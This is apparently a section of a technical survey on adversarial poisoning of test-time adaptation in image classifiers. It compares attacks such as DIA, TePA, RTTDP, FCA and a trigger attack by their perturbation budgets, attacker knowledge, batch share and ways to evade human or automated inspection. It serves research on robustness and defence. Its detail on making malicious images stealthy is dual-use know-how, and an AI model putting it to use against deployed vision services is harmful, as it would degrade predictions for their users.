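Nguyen and Nguyen compare budgets of 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255 against five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C. The attack's success rate is between 90% and 96% at 16/255, and it falls as the budget shrinks for every method. The attacker controls half of the batch in these tests, so even controlling that many images does not fully make up for a tighter budget.

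This attack also weakens when the attacker controls fewer images. With the budget still at 16/255, the average success rate was about 60% when the attacker's share of the batch varied at random between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%.

Su and colleagues use "attack budget" to mean the share of malicious images in the stream, not the permitted change per pixel. Their strongest attack on TENT pushes the predictions for the malicious images towards an even spread over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error rate on benign images from about 20% to 39% when the attacker supplied 10% of the images, to 62% at 20% and to 74% at 50%.

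Their test of the number of PGD steps also gives evidence about the pixel budget, because the perturbation starts at zero and each step changes a pixel value by 0.01. After ten steps, no value can have moved by more than 0.1, or about 26 levels, so the effective budget is about 26/255 even if the stated limit is higher.

| PGD steps | Largest possible change | Error rate on benign images, TENT |
|---|---|---|
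| 10 | 0.1 (about 26/255) | 67.0% |
| 20 | 0.2 (51/255) | 74.4% |
| 40 | 0.3 (about 77/255) | 73.9% |

Most of the damage is therefore possible with a third of the stated budget. The ten-step attack also had fewer steps to find a good perturbation, so a longer search within 26/255 might do more damage. The result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the benefit of a larger budget levels off by 32/255, even though Su and colleagues aim mainly at the parameter updates and measure errors on all benign images. Their strongest attack against EATA, which filters out uncertain images, makes the model confident in a wrong class for each malicious image. This attack needed more steps, and its error rate rose from 39.7% after 20 steps to 45.2% after 40 and 46.0% after 50.

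Su and colleagues use a budget of 0.3, which is far too large to count as a small perturbation on an ordinary picture. It allows every pixel value to change by up to 77 levels, well above the 46-level standard deviation of severity-3 Gaussian noise on large images. They suggest that the malicious images could still evade human inspection because severity-5 corruption makes the added noise less noticeable, but they support this with only a few example pictures and did not test it with viewers.

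The difference in budgets also makes attacks harder to compare. Nguyen and Nguyen cite Su and colleagues as the precedent for using 16/255, but the limit in Su and colleagues' appendix is almost five times as large. Nguyen and Nguyen report a 90% success rate for their own attack and 25% for their adaptation of the RTTDP attack, both at 16/255 against TENT on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger. Part of that gap may exist because RTTDP was designed for a much larger budget.

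## Other ways to combine a corruption with an attack

The budgets compared so far limit how much an attacker may change an image that is already corrupted. An attacker could instead perturb the image before it is corrupted, split one budget between the corruption and the perturbation, or adjust the corruption itself. Each method permits a different set of images, so a success rate measured for one does not apply to the others.

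### Perturbing before the corruption

The standard construction permits every valid image $C(x)+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. Reversing the order permits

$$\{\,C(x+\delta):\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The corruption can also come after the attack, when the attacker loses control of the picture before the network receives it. For example, someone might alter a printed sign that a camera then photographs through fog, or upload an altered picture that the service then compresses.

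Blur shows how much the order can matter. If the attacker alternately adds and subtracts 8 along a row of pixels with the value 100, the row becomes 108, 92, 108, 92. A blur that averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour then returns every value to 100. Averaging over three pixels instead leaves a ripple of 2.7 levels. A coarser pattern survives much better. If the attacker raises six neighbouring pixels by 8 and lowers the next six by 8, the three-pixel average preserves the full 8 levels except where the blocks meet.

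Because this kind of blur only takes averages,

$$C(x+\delta)=C(x)+C(\delta), \qquad \|C(\delta)\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Every image that the reversed order permits is therefore within epsilon of the blurred picture, so the standard construction permits it too. The standard construction can also add an alternating pattern of 8 levels to the blurred picture, which no perturbation of the sharp picture within the same budget can do. An ideal attacker thus does at least as well by perturbing last. The same holds for pixelation, which averages over blocks, and for the contrast corruption, which moves every value towards the average colour. At severity 3, the contrast corruption shrinks an alternating perturbation of 8 levels to 1.6 levels.

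Clipping can also erase a perturbation. If a corruption brightens every value by 50 levels, a pixel at 230 would reach 280, so it is clipped to 255. Shifting that pixel by up to 8 levels before the brightening still leaves it at 255, whereas an attacker who shifts it afterward can lower it to 247. Impulse noise erases perturbations too, because it overwrites the pixels it hits.

When the corruption is additive noise, it hardly matters whether the noise or the perturbation is added first, provided the attacker knows the noise. The image, the perturbation and the noise add up to the same total apart from clipping. But an attacker usually cannot know noise that is added after the perturbation, so the perturbation has to work across many possible noise samples, which is harder than fitting it to one known noisy image.

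Some changes to an image enlarge a perturbation instead. Raising the contrast by 30% turns a perturbation of 8 levels into one of 10.4, so adding the perturbation before raising the contrast could in principle help the attacker.

### What composite attacks found about order

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of order on attacks that change the label of the attacked image itself. Their composite adversarial attack applies up to six changes in sequence, each with its own limit:

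| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hue | any position on the colour wheel |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Brightness | up to a fifth of the full scale, up or down |
| Rotation | 10 degrees either way |
| L-infinity perturbation | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The attacker tunes each change with PGD, so the colour changes and rotations are themselves attacks, unlike the random corruptions in a corruption benchmark.

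One experiment paired the L-infinity perturbation with each of the other changes, in both orders. The next table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with L-infinity adversarial training, counting only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

| Other change | Perturbation last | Perturbation first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
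| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |

Applying the perturbation last was more effective in every pair, by 3 to 9 points. Against an ordinarily trained network, the attack succeeded on practically every image in either order, so any effect of order could not be detected.

These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the attack searches. It tunes one change at a time, so a perturbation that comes first is tuned without accounting for the rotation or contrast change that follows. The search also stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, so later changes that might undo a successful perturbation are never applied. If the corruption always comes last, as when a service compresses every upload, perturbing first could be a much greater disadvantage than it is in the table.

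Tuning all the changes together weakened the attack, although it should help an early perturbation allow for later changes. With all six changes on CIFAR-10, tuning them one at a time fooled an L-infinity-trained network on about 96% of the images it had labelled correctly, compared with 72% for joint tuning. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the larger number of variables makes the search harder.

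Six changes can come in 720 different orders, so the attack also learns the order by gradient descent. It gives each change a weight for each position in the order and builds an image that blends the changes in those proportions. It updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on this image, then converts them into a definite order. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network labelled 10.8% of images correctly when the order was random and 3.7% when the attack had learned it. Across the networks tested, learning the order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

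Resistance to an L-infinity perturbation is a poor predictor of resistance to these combinations. In *CARBEN*, an interactive demonstration and ranking, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) re-ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under composite attacks. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.38 for all six changes and 0.16 without the L-infinity perturbation. With only ten networks, neither figure is clearly different from zero. One network in their ranking kept an accuracy of 66.1% under AutoAttack but only 4.9% under all six changes. Another, which they had trained on composite attacks, kept 41.9% under AutoAttack and 21.7% under all six changes.

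Croce and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of networks changed little on corrupted images. Their corruptions were fixed in advance, whereas a composite attacker tunes every change against the network.

### A shared budget

In a composite attack, every change may use its full limit, so the permitted damage grows with each change the attacker adds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an attacker who has to divide one allowance between two types of perturbation. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets that each type permits on its own. The attacker picks a share $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and combines

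$$r_1\in\beta S_1 \quad\text{with}\quad r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2$$

Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine combination. Suppose the separate limits are 8 levels for an L-infinity perturbation and 20 degrees for a rotation. The attacker may then use 8 levels and no rotation, 4 levels and 10 degrees, or 2 levels and 15 degrees, but not 8 levels and 20 degrees. In their experiments with rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh scale the number of positions the image can take rather than the angle.

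Their baseline is an attacker who chooses one type for each image, whichever works better. For a linear classifier and two types of norm-limited noise, they prove that mixing brings no advantage over this choice. The reason is simple. If one type can shift the classifier's score by at most $a$ and the other by at most $b$, a mixture can shift it by at most

$$\beta a+(1-\beta)b\le\max(a,b)$$

An attacker allowed to use both types in full can shift the score by $a+b$, which is twice the shift from either type alone when the two are equally strong.

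Rotations and shifts move pixels instead of adding to them, so this argument does not cover them. In a simple statistical model, Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing them with an L-infinity perturbation is strictly stronger than choosing one, even against a linear classifier. This is plausibly because halving the number of positions reduces the attack's effect by less than half, since the best of 24 positions is often nearly as harmful as the best of 49. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved in the same way. Mixing noise with rotations and shifts lowered their accuracy further, but mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise did not.

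#### The objection to sharing

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that sharing "unreasonably constrains the power of the compositional adversary". In their example pictures, a rotated image looks the same to people with or without a full L-infinity perturbation, so they see no reason to make the attacker give up part of one to use the other. They therefore permit

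$$\{\,T(x)+\delta:\ T \text{ within its limits},\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $T$ is a rotation followed by a shift. This is an L-infinity ball around every permitted transformed image. The standard construction has the same form but uses a single ball, around one corrupted image.

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with TRADES, which rewards both accuracy on the original images and stable predictions under attack. The attack tries 300 combinations of rotation and shift, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then searches for the best L-infinity perturbation of the transformed image.

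| Attacks used in training | Accuracy when the attacker uses one type | Accuracy when the attacker uses both in full |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity perturbations only | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| whichever type was worse for each image | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| both together | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| a random choice of L-infinity, spatial or combined attack | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The second row is the best evidence for the objection. This network seems to resist both types well when the attacker must choose between them, but it loses 36 points of accuracy when the attacker uses both in full. The true accuracies could be lower, because the most harmful rotation is not always the best starting point for the perturbation.

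These tests do not include the affine attacker. Its permitted set contains every single-type attack and lies inside the full combination, so with an ideal search, accuracy against it would fall between the two columns.

The objection is even stronger when images are corrupted before the attacker receives them. Fog in the scene or dirt on the lens would be there without an attack, so counting it against the attacker's budget would make a stream of foggy images look safer than it is. A shared budget is easier to defend when the attacker adds both the corruption and the perturbation to a clean image and someone may compare the result with the original, because both then add to what that person notices.

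### Adversarially optimised snow and fog

An attacker can also adjust the corruption itself instead of adding a separate perturbation. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built snow and fog generators for this purpose in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Both generators start from a clean image and are differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each setting affects the network's loss.

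The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds. It starts with a few widely spaced values and fills in the points between them, from coarse to fine. Each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus an offset, which shrinks as the points get closer together. Ordinary fog uses random offsets, but the attack adjusts the algorithm's parameters by gradient descent to place thick and thin patches of haze where they most harm the classifier's accuracy.

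The snow generator covers small regions of the picture with randomly placed flakes and lets the attacker tune their intensity and direction. Kang and colleagues found that the optimised flakes were lighter than random ones but did more damage. This makes an attack harder to recognise by the amount of snow.

#### What the generator limits

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the 2023 revision of the same paper, write the permitted set as

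$$\{\,A(x,z):\ \|z\|_p\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $A$ is the generator, $z$ is the list of settings that the attacker tunes, and $p$ is 2 or infinity. The limit applies to the settings and not to the pixels, even when it is an L-infinity limit. A single flake may lift a pixel from 90 to 200, far beyond a pixel budget of 8 levels. The attacker cannot, however, add arbitrary grain to an empty stretch of sky, which a pixel budget would allow.

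The 2019 generators, which Wu and colleagues used for the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), differ slightly in that the attacker searches the same range of settings at every strength, and epsilon controls the size of the distortion. Epsilon values don't correspond to pixel levels in any fixed way. For example, Kang and colleagues trained one network against fog with an epsilon of 8,192 and another against snow with an epsilon of 8.

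Optimising a corruption changes what the test measures. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a network's performance on random versions of their corruptions correlates with its performance on ImageNet-C. Results on the optimised versions look more like those for norm-limited attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.1% under the revised snow attack. Good performance on ordinary snow is therefore weak evidence of robustness to snow optimised by an attacker.

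Resistance to pixel perturbations does not guarantee resistance to other attacks. Kang and colleagues scored networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A score of 100 roughly means that a network resists an attack as well as networks trained against it. Raising the L-infinity budget used in training from 8 to 32 levels improved the score against L-infinity attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against six other attacks, including snow and fog, from 42.2 to 31.8.

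#### Results in the Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues applied optimised snow to clean ImageNet images and placed the results in batches of ImageNet-C images with snow. They did the same with fog. Both experiments used the targeted attack, with 20 malicious images in each batch of 200.

| Adaptation method | Success with optimised snow | Success with optimised fog |
|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 64% | 84% |
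| TENT | 68% | 76% |
| Pseudo-labelling, most likely class | 68% | 72% |
| Pseudo-labelling, full probabilities | 60% | 76% |
| Pseudo-labelling, robust loss | 68% | 76% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labelling | 60% | 76% |

These figures are imprecise because there were only 25 trials per corruption. For TeBN, the measured rate was 64% with snow and 84% with fog, but the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80% and from about 65% to 94%, respectively. These ranges overlap, so the results do not establish that fog hides the attack better than snow. The similar figures for the other five methods add little certainty, because all six methods rely on the same batch statistics and were tested on the same small set of corrupted images.

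With no limit on the pixels, 20 malicious images succeeded in every trial, including all those with snow and fog. The disguise clearly weakens the attack with snow, where even the top of the range for TeBN is about 80%. It probably weakens the attack with fog too, though the difference between 21 successes out of 25 against TeBN and 25 out of 25 could be due to chance.

The results with fewer images give a better idea of how many extra images the disguise requires. Attacks using five images with no pixel limit succeeded in 56% to 72% of the snow trials, depending on the adaptation method, and in 68% to 88% of the fog trials. Twenty images with optimised snow or fog did about as well, so the disguise may require roughly four times as many images. A pixel limit of 8/255 seemed to require about twice as many as no limit. The comparison is rough because the estimate for the 8/255 limit is for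 near-certain success across all corruptions.

A lower success rate is expected because the snow attacker controls only the intensity and direction of the flakes, while the pixel attacker controls every pixel value separately. Raising the generator's strength setting would give the attacker more influence, but the heavier snow or fog might stand out in the batch.

Optimised snow may also be distinguishable from ordinary ImageNet-C snow. ImageNet-C draws all the snow in a picture at one angle, while the optimised flakes fall at several angles. People may not notice this in a single picture, but a program that measures the direction of the streaks might. Both kinds of snow are computer-generated, so the experiment does not show whether pictures with optimised snow would stand out among photographs of a real snowfall.

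### Matching the method to the inspection

The most relevant test depends on which pictures an inspector can see.

| What the inspector sees | Closest match |
|---|---|
| the corrupted picture with and without the attack | an L-infinity perturbation of the corrupted image |
| the attacker's picture before the corruption | a perturbation followed by the corruption |
| the clean original and the final picture | a shared budget |
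| only the final picture, among others with the same corruption | optimised snow or fog |

An inspector might see the picture before the corruption. For example, someone might check a sign before it goes up beside a foggy road, or a service might examine uploads before compressing them. Testing only the standard construction would then overstate the danger from fine-grained perturbations, because the later corruption can cancel them.

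A shared budget imperfectly models what someone would notice when comparing an image with its clean original. It limits the attacker's combined use of rotation and pixel perturbation, but people do not necessarily notice half the allowed amount of each as much as the full amount of one. It is still a better model of this comparison than the standard construction, which does not limit the distance from the clean image at all.

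Someone who checks a live stream usually sees only the final images, so whether optimised weather is the best test depends on the corruption. Heavy Gaussian noise already hides a small pixel perturbation well, so the attacker gains little by optimising the noise generator. Fog hides such a perturbation less well. Optimised fog avoids this problem by changing only the shape of the haze, which may justify the extra images it requires.

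The snow and fog generators need a clean picture, though one is easy to find online, whereas an L-infinity perturbation can be added to an image that is already corrupted. An attacker with a clean picture could also optimise the fog and then add a small perturbation. This can produce more images than optimised fog alone, so a defence that resists each method separately might still fail against the combination.

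With any of these methods, an attacker who wanted to get past an automatic check of the network's activations or predictions would have to add a penalty for unusual values to the attack loss.

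## Whether bounded attacks give a realistic estimate of risk

The reasoning behind testing malicious images under an L-infinity budget runs roughly as follows:

1. Operators may inspect incoming images and reject any that look odd.
2. A malicious image within the budget resembles an ordinary corrupted image.
3. An attack that succeeds within the budget therefore poses a risk that inspection would not remove.

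Wu and colleagues make this argument briefly. They say that getting past manual inspection is "sometimes worthwhile" for an attacker, and they use the perturbation budget as one way to do it.

### How well the argument holds

People are unlikely to look at every image that a busy service labels, but they might check a sample. Suppose an inspector views 1% of the images, chosen at random. The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) needs roughly 16 malicious images in a batch without a budget and roughly 32 with a budget of 8/255. The inspector's chance of viewing at least one of them is about 15% in the first case and 28% in the second. A budget therefore makes each malicious image less suspicious but requires the attacker to use more of them. If the inspector always recognises an unbounded malicious image, the budget helps the attacker only when the inspector overlooks more than about half of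 the bounded ones.

No viewer test has measured how often people overlook bounded malicious images, and the answer probably depends on how well the corruption hides them.

Software may inspect the images instead of people. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, point out that a trained detector can reject perturbed images that look normal to people. An operator could also monitor the model's output instead of the images. Nguyen and Nguyen expect such monitoring, because an operator without correct labels can still notice that the model has suddenly started predicting one label often. The argument for a pixel budget therefore applies mainly when people look at individual images.

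An attack that succeeds within a budget shows that an attacker with the assumed knowledge could get past a human viewer. But failure within the budget is little evidence of safety, because an attacker who expects no inspection can exceed it.

### Batches that nobody inspects

In an evasion attack, the budget also keeps the content of the picture the same, so that a changed label counts as an error. If an attacker could repaint a dog as a cat, the label "cat" would be correct. In DIA, the error occurs on a benign image that the attacker never touches, so its correct label doesn't depend on what the malicious images show.

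For this reason, Wu and colleagues require only that images be valid in their main experiments and do not bound the perturbation. Where nobody inspects the batch, those results are the relevant ones, and a test bounded at 8/255 would underestimate the risk from an attacker with the same knowledge.

An attack may not even need a computed perturbation. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack TePA and tested it on four adaptation methods. One of them, DUA, keeps running normalisation statistics and moves them slightly towards those of each new image. Against DUA, the attacker added random Gaussian noise to pictures, without using a gradient or a model. Ten such pictures reduced a network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. Gaussian noise has no strict L-infinity limit, and these malicious images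 are ordinary corrupted images. They would stand out among clean pictures, but perhaps not in a stream where noise is common.

### Assumptions that a pixel budget does not change

A budget limits what the attacker may submit, but not what the attacker knows about the model and the other images, or how much of the batch the attacker controls. DIA's attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other users' images. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider could have this access. Later attacks drop some of these advantages and add others.

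Su and colleagues designed their RTTDP protocol to make the attacker's knowledge more realistic. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), which does not need correct labels. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack affects only images that carry a trigger, and Hoang and colleagues' RIP attack leaves every pixel unchanged.

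| Attack | Pixel budget | What the attacker knows about the model | Sees other users' images | Correct labels needed | Attacker's share in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | none in most tests | current weights | yes | those of benign images, except in the basic targeted attack | 2.5–20% of the batch |
| TePA | 32/255, or random noise against DUA | adaptation method, and the kind of data used in training | no | only to train a substitute model | varies, up to the whole stream |
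| RTTDP attacks | about 77/255 | initial weights, and the predictions for the attacker's own images | no | those of the attacker's own images | 50% of the stream |
| FCA | 8/255 | current weights and adaptation method | yes | none | 20% of the batch |
| Trigger attack | 16/255 | initial weights | no | none | 50% of the batch |
| RIP | 0 | predicted labels for the attacker's own images | no | those of the attacker's own images | 64 images in each of 500 rounds |

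The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge don't reliably reflect these differences. Su and colleagues call TePA a grey-box attack, Rifat and colleagues call it black-box, and Hoang and colleagues call it white-box. Nguyen and Nguyen list FCA as a grey-box attack that needs no access to user data, but FCA's main tests give the attacker the current weights, and its loss function uses the benign images in the batch.

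Testing with a small pixel budget and an insider's knowledge sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from outsiders, because the budget makes the attack weaker than an outsider's might be, while the knowledge makes it stronger.

### Knowledge of the weights

Su and colleagues object that the weights change with every batch and normally stay on the operator's server, where other users cannot read them. In TePA, Cong and colleagues attacked without access to the target's weights. They trained a substitute network, with a different architecture from the target's, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size. They perturbed images until the substitute became very uncertain about them, and submitted these images to the target.

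Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the attack needed thousands of malicious images to do moderate damage. Forty batches of 200 lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on foggy images and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. When only a fifth of the stream was malicious, the drop ranged from 2.9 points on clean images to 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

Knowing the initial weights helps an attacker much more, and many operators start from a public model. In RTTDP, the attacker copies that model and updates the copy after each submission to match the probabilities the service returned. Su and colleagues compared this copy with the real current weights in two attacks on TENT. One attack produced an error rate of 54.1% with the copy and 56.8% with the real weights, and the other produced 73.9% and 73.6%. Keeping the current weights secret therefore gave almost no protection. The copying requires the service to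 return probabilities, and some services might return only a label.

FCA also remains effective with only the initial weights. The error rate it caused in TENT on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 38.0% to 36.0%. The error rate for TeBN also fell, from 38.9% to 36.0%, which is odd because TeBN never changes its learned weights. Some of these small differences may therefore have other causes.

The objection about secret weights also depends on how the operator runs the model. *FedPoisonTTP* considers a federated system, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own images and a server combines their updates. The server sends the combined model to the participating devices in each round, so an attacker who controls one of them receives the current shared weights in normal operation. The attacker still cannot see the other devices' images or updates.

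### Sight of other users' images

Wu and colleagues' attacker still had the target image and the current weights even when it could not see the rest of the batch. RTTDP removes these advantages too. It also requires the attack to happen while the service is running, and counts every image the attacker submits towards the attacker's share of the stream.

Su and colleagues first considered running DIA on the attacker's own images, perturbing some of them to cause errors on the rest. They identified two problems with this approach. Half of the attacker's images would carry no perturbation, and the perturbed half would work mainly by distorting the statistics of their own batch, which would have little effect on benign images in a different batch.

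To harm later batches, the attacker has to make the model learn a mistake that persists in its parameters. If the malicious images produce activations unlike those of any benign image, the mistake rarely applies to benign images. Su and colleagues plotted the activations just before the network's final layer and found that ordinary attack losses pushed the malicious images' activations far from those of the benign images.

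They therefore add a feature-consistency term to the attack loss. For each layer $l$, they calculate the mean $\mu^l$ and covariance $\Sigma^l$ of the activations that the unperturbed image produces at its different locations, and the same quantities $\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$ for the perturbed image. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\big)$$

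where $L$ is the number of layers and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The weight on each layer's divergence starts at zero and grows during the attack for as long as the two distributions differ. The network's final features stay unconstrained, since the attack has to change the prediction.

The theoretical justification is that if malicious and benign images had the same distribution, they would have the same expected attack loss. Matching their means and covariances is weaker than matching their distributions, so the argument makes transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

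This term gives the attacker a reason to make its images resemble benign ones even if nobody is inspecting them, because similar activations can make an attack more effective, whereas a pixel budget only restricts the attacker. The benefit depends on the attack. Against TENT, the term raised the error rate from 20.2% to 54.1% for the attack that makes the model confident in wrong classes, but made almost no difference for the attack that aims at an even spread over the wrong classes, where the error rate went from 72.8% to 73.9%. When the attacker used the initial weights without updating the copy, the term reduced the even-spread attack's error rate from 63.0% to 37.3%.

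#### Results under the RTTDP protocol

The main tests used severity-5 corruptions, one type after another, without resetting the model. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half of the stream is malicious, with the new attacks in the last two columns.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Adapted DIA | Adapted TePA | Confident wrong class | Even spread over wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
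| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling, robust loss | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

SAR filters out unreliable images and avoids parameter settings where small changes have large effects. CoTTA averages its weights over many updates, and ROID repeatedly mixes the initial weights back in. Without adaptation, the network's error rate is 43.8%. Under the strongest attack, TENT does far worse than this, while CoTTA and ROID keep nearly all of their benefit.

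The attack that makes the model confident in a wrong class also spreads the malicious images over many classes. Without this step, the model would assign most of them to whichever wrong class it already favours. EATA and ROID would then give them less weight, because both methods discount predictions that have become too common.

Su and colleagues conclude from the results for existing attacks that adaptation methods "are more robust than previously believed". The comparison may be unfair to DIA. The formal description puts malicious and benign images in the same batch, but the appendix describes separate malicious batches placed between benign ones. With separate batches, DIA cannot use the shared normalisation statistics it mainly relies on. Giving DIA the updated copy and the feature-consistency term raised its error rate against TENT only from 26.0% to 27.0%.

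Rifat and colleagues' tests support this explanation. They placed DIA's malicious images in the same batch as the benign ones and gave the attacker only the initial weights. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and malicious images making up a fifth of the batch, DIA raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to 31.8%. That attacker also had the correct labels and could see the benign images, so the two tests differ in more than how the batches were arranged.

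Even without an attacker, TENT has an error rate of 60.3% on the continuous CIFAR-100-C stream, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted network. The strongest attack raises TENT's error rate to 92.1%. But an older attack that pushes every malicious image towards one particular wrong label lowers it to 33.9%, so malicious images can accidentally stabilise a method that is already failing.

CoTTA and ROID are less secure on ImageNet-C. The most damaging attack there makes the model as wrong as possible about the malicious images, without a feature-consistency term. It raised CoTTA's error rate from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%.

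RTTDP makes more realistic assumptions than DIA about what the attacker can see, but it lets the attacker control half of the stream and gives it a very large pixel budget. The high error rates for TENT and the low ones for CoTTA therefore don't show what an outsider could do with a few barely altered images.

### Knowledge of the correct labels

Rifat and colleagues argue that even an insider would not have the correct labels that the indiscriminate version of DIA needs, because the operator has only the model's predictions. This objection does not apply to the basic targeted attack.

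They tested how much the labels matter by giving DIA the model's predicted labels instead. These are the error rates of TeBN on benign images, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 and a budget of 8/255:

| Benchmark | No attack | DIA, correct labels | DIA, predicted labels | FCA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
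| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

DIA becomes nearly harmless on the two CIFAR benchmarks when it uses predicted labels. Rifat and colleagues' explanation, errors in the predictions, does not fit the pattern well, because the attack keeps only 8% of its effect on CIFAR-10-C, where about 80% of the predicted labels are correct, but about a third on ImageNet-C, where only 56% are correct.

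FCA restores the lost damage by using the network's last-layer features, from which the network calculates its class scores. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their own average. The attack loss disrupts these clusters. It pushes each benign image's features away from the average of its predicted class, pulls them towards the average of the whole batch, and makes them differ as much as possible before and after adaptation. The last part has the largest effect, raising TeBN's error rate on CIFAR-10-C to 34.3% on its own, while neither of the others alone raises it above 23.2%.

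FCA does more damage than DIA on CIFAR-10-C even though DIA has the correct labels. One possible reason is that DIA's loss can improve without any new errors.

Even if an attack fails without a piece of information, other attacks may still succeed without it. A defender who had tested only DIA with predicted labels would have wrongly concluded that keeping labels secret protects the system. The same caution applies to the results for adapted DIA under the RTTDP protocol.

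### Share of the batch and lasting damage

The share of test data an attacker controls often matters more than the pixel budget. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10-C, FCA raised TeBN's error rate by about 5 percentage points when the attacker controlled 5% of the batch, and by 30 points when they controlled 40%. An attacker needs far more submissions to reach 10% of the traffic on a popular service than on a small one.

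Under the RTTDP protocol, some methods look much safer when the attacker supplies less of the stream. When the attacker supplies half, the most damaging attack raises EATA's error rate by 27 points and SAR's by 8. At 10%, the increases fall to 4 points and 1 point, but TENT remains vulnerable.

The risk also depends on how long the damage lasts. With TeBN, a malicious image affects only its own batch, because TeBN calculates new statistics for each batch. Methods that update parameters or keep running statistics can carry the damage into later batches, but they can also recover. Cong and colleagues fed DUA 500 benign and 500 malicious images in both orders, then measured its accuracy on images blurred by frosted glass. Accuracy was 44.4% when the malicious images came last and 66.2% when the benign ones did.

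Rifat and colleagues add that an operator can remove accumulated damage by resetting the model often. Resets would weaken TePA and the RTTDP attacks, which build up harm over many batches, but would not stop DIA or FCA, which can change predictions within a single batch.

### Attacks on selected images

An attack that causes errors everywhere, or gives many images the same label, may alert an operator who monitors the predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their trigger attack, published in May 2026, to avoid such detection. The attacker knows the initial weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or any other user's images.

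On ImageNet-C, with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 95% to 97% of the time when the trigger was a faint wave pattern and 88% to 92% of the time when it was a small patch, depending on the adaptation method. Without the attack, the model gave the chosen label to almost none of the images carrying a trigger. A version of FCA adapted to the same task did nearly as well with the wave pattern, at 87% to 96%, but changed the model's predictions on other images more.

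Nguyen and Nguyen measure how stealthy the attack is by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack shifted the distribution of predicted labels much less than FCA did, with a KL divergence of 0.006 compared with more than 0.03. These measures do not cover what the malicious images look like, so a person looking at a batch could reach a different conclusion from a program that monitors predictions.

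The attack also gives up one of DIA's main advantages, which is that the targeted images do not have to be modified. The attacker must get the trigger into another user's picture, for example as a sticker on an object the user photographs or as a mark in content the attacker supplies. The budget of 16/255 applies only to the images the attacker submits, so it does not limit how visible the trigger is. The attacker must also control a large share of the batch.

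### An attack that changes no pixels

Hoang and colleagues' RIP attack is the limiting case, with a perturbation budget of zero. The attacker cannot alter the corrupted base images and can choose only which ones to submit and how often. The attack works by collecting images of one class that the model has mislabelled and submitting them repeatedly. This requires labelled images and the service's predicted labels, but no knowledge of the model's weights or the adaptation method.

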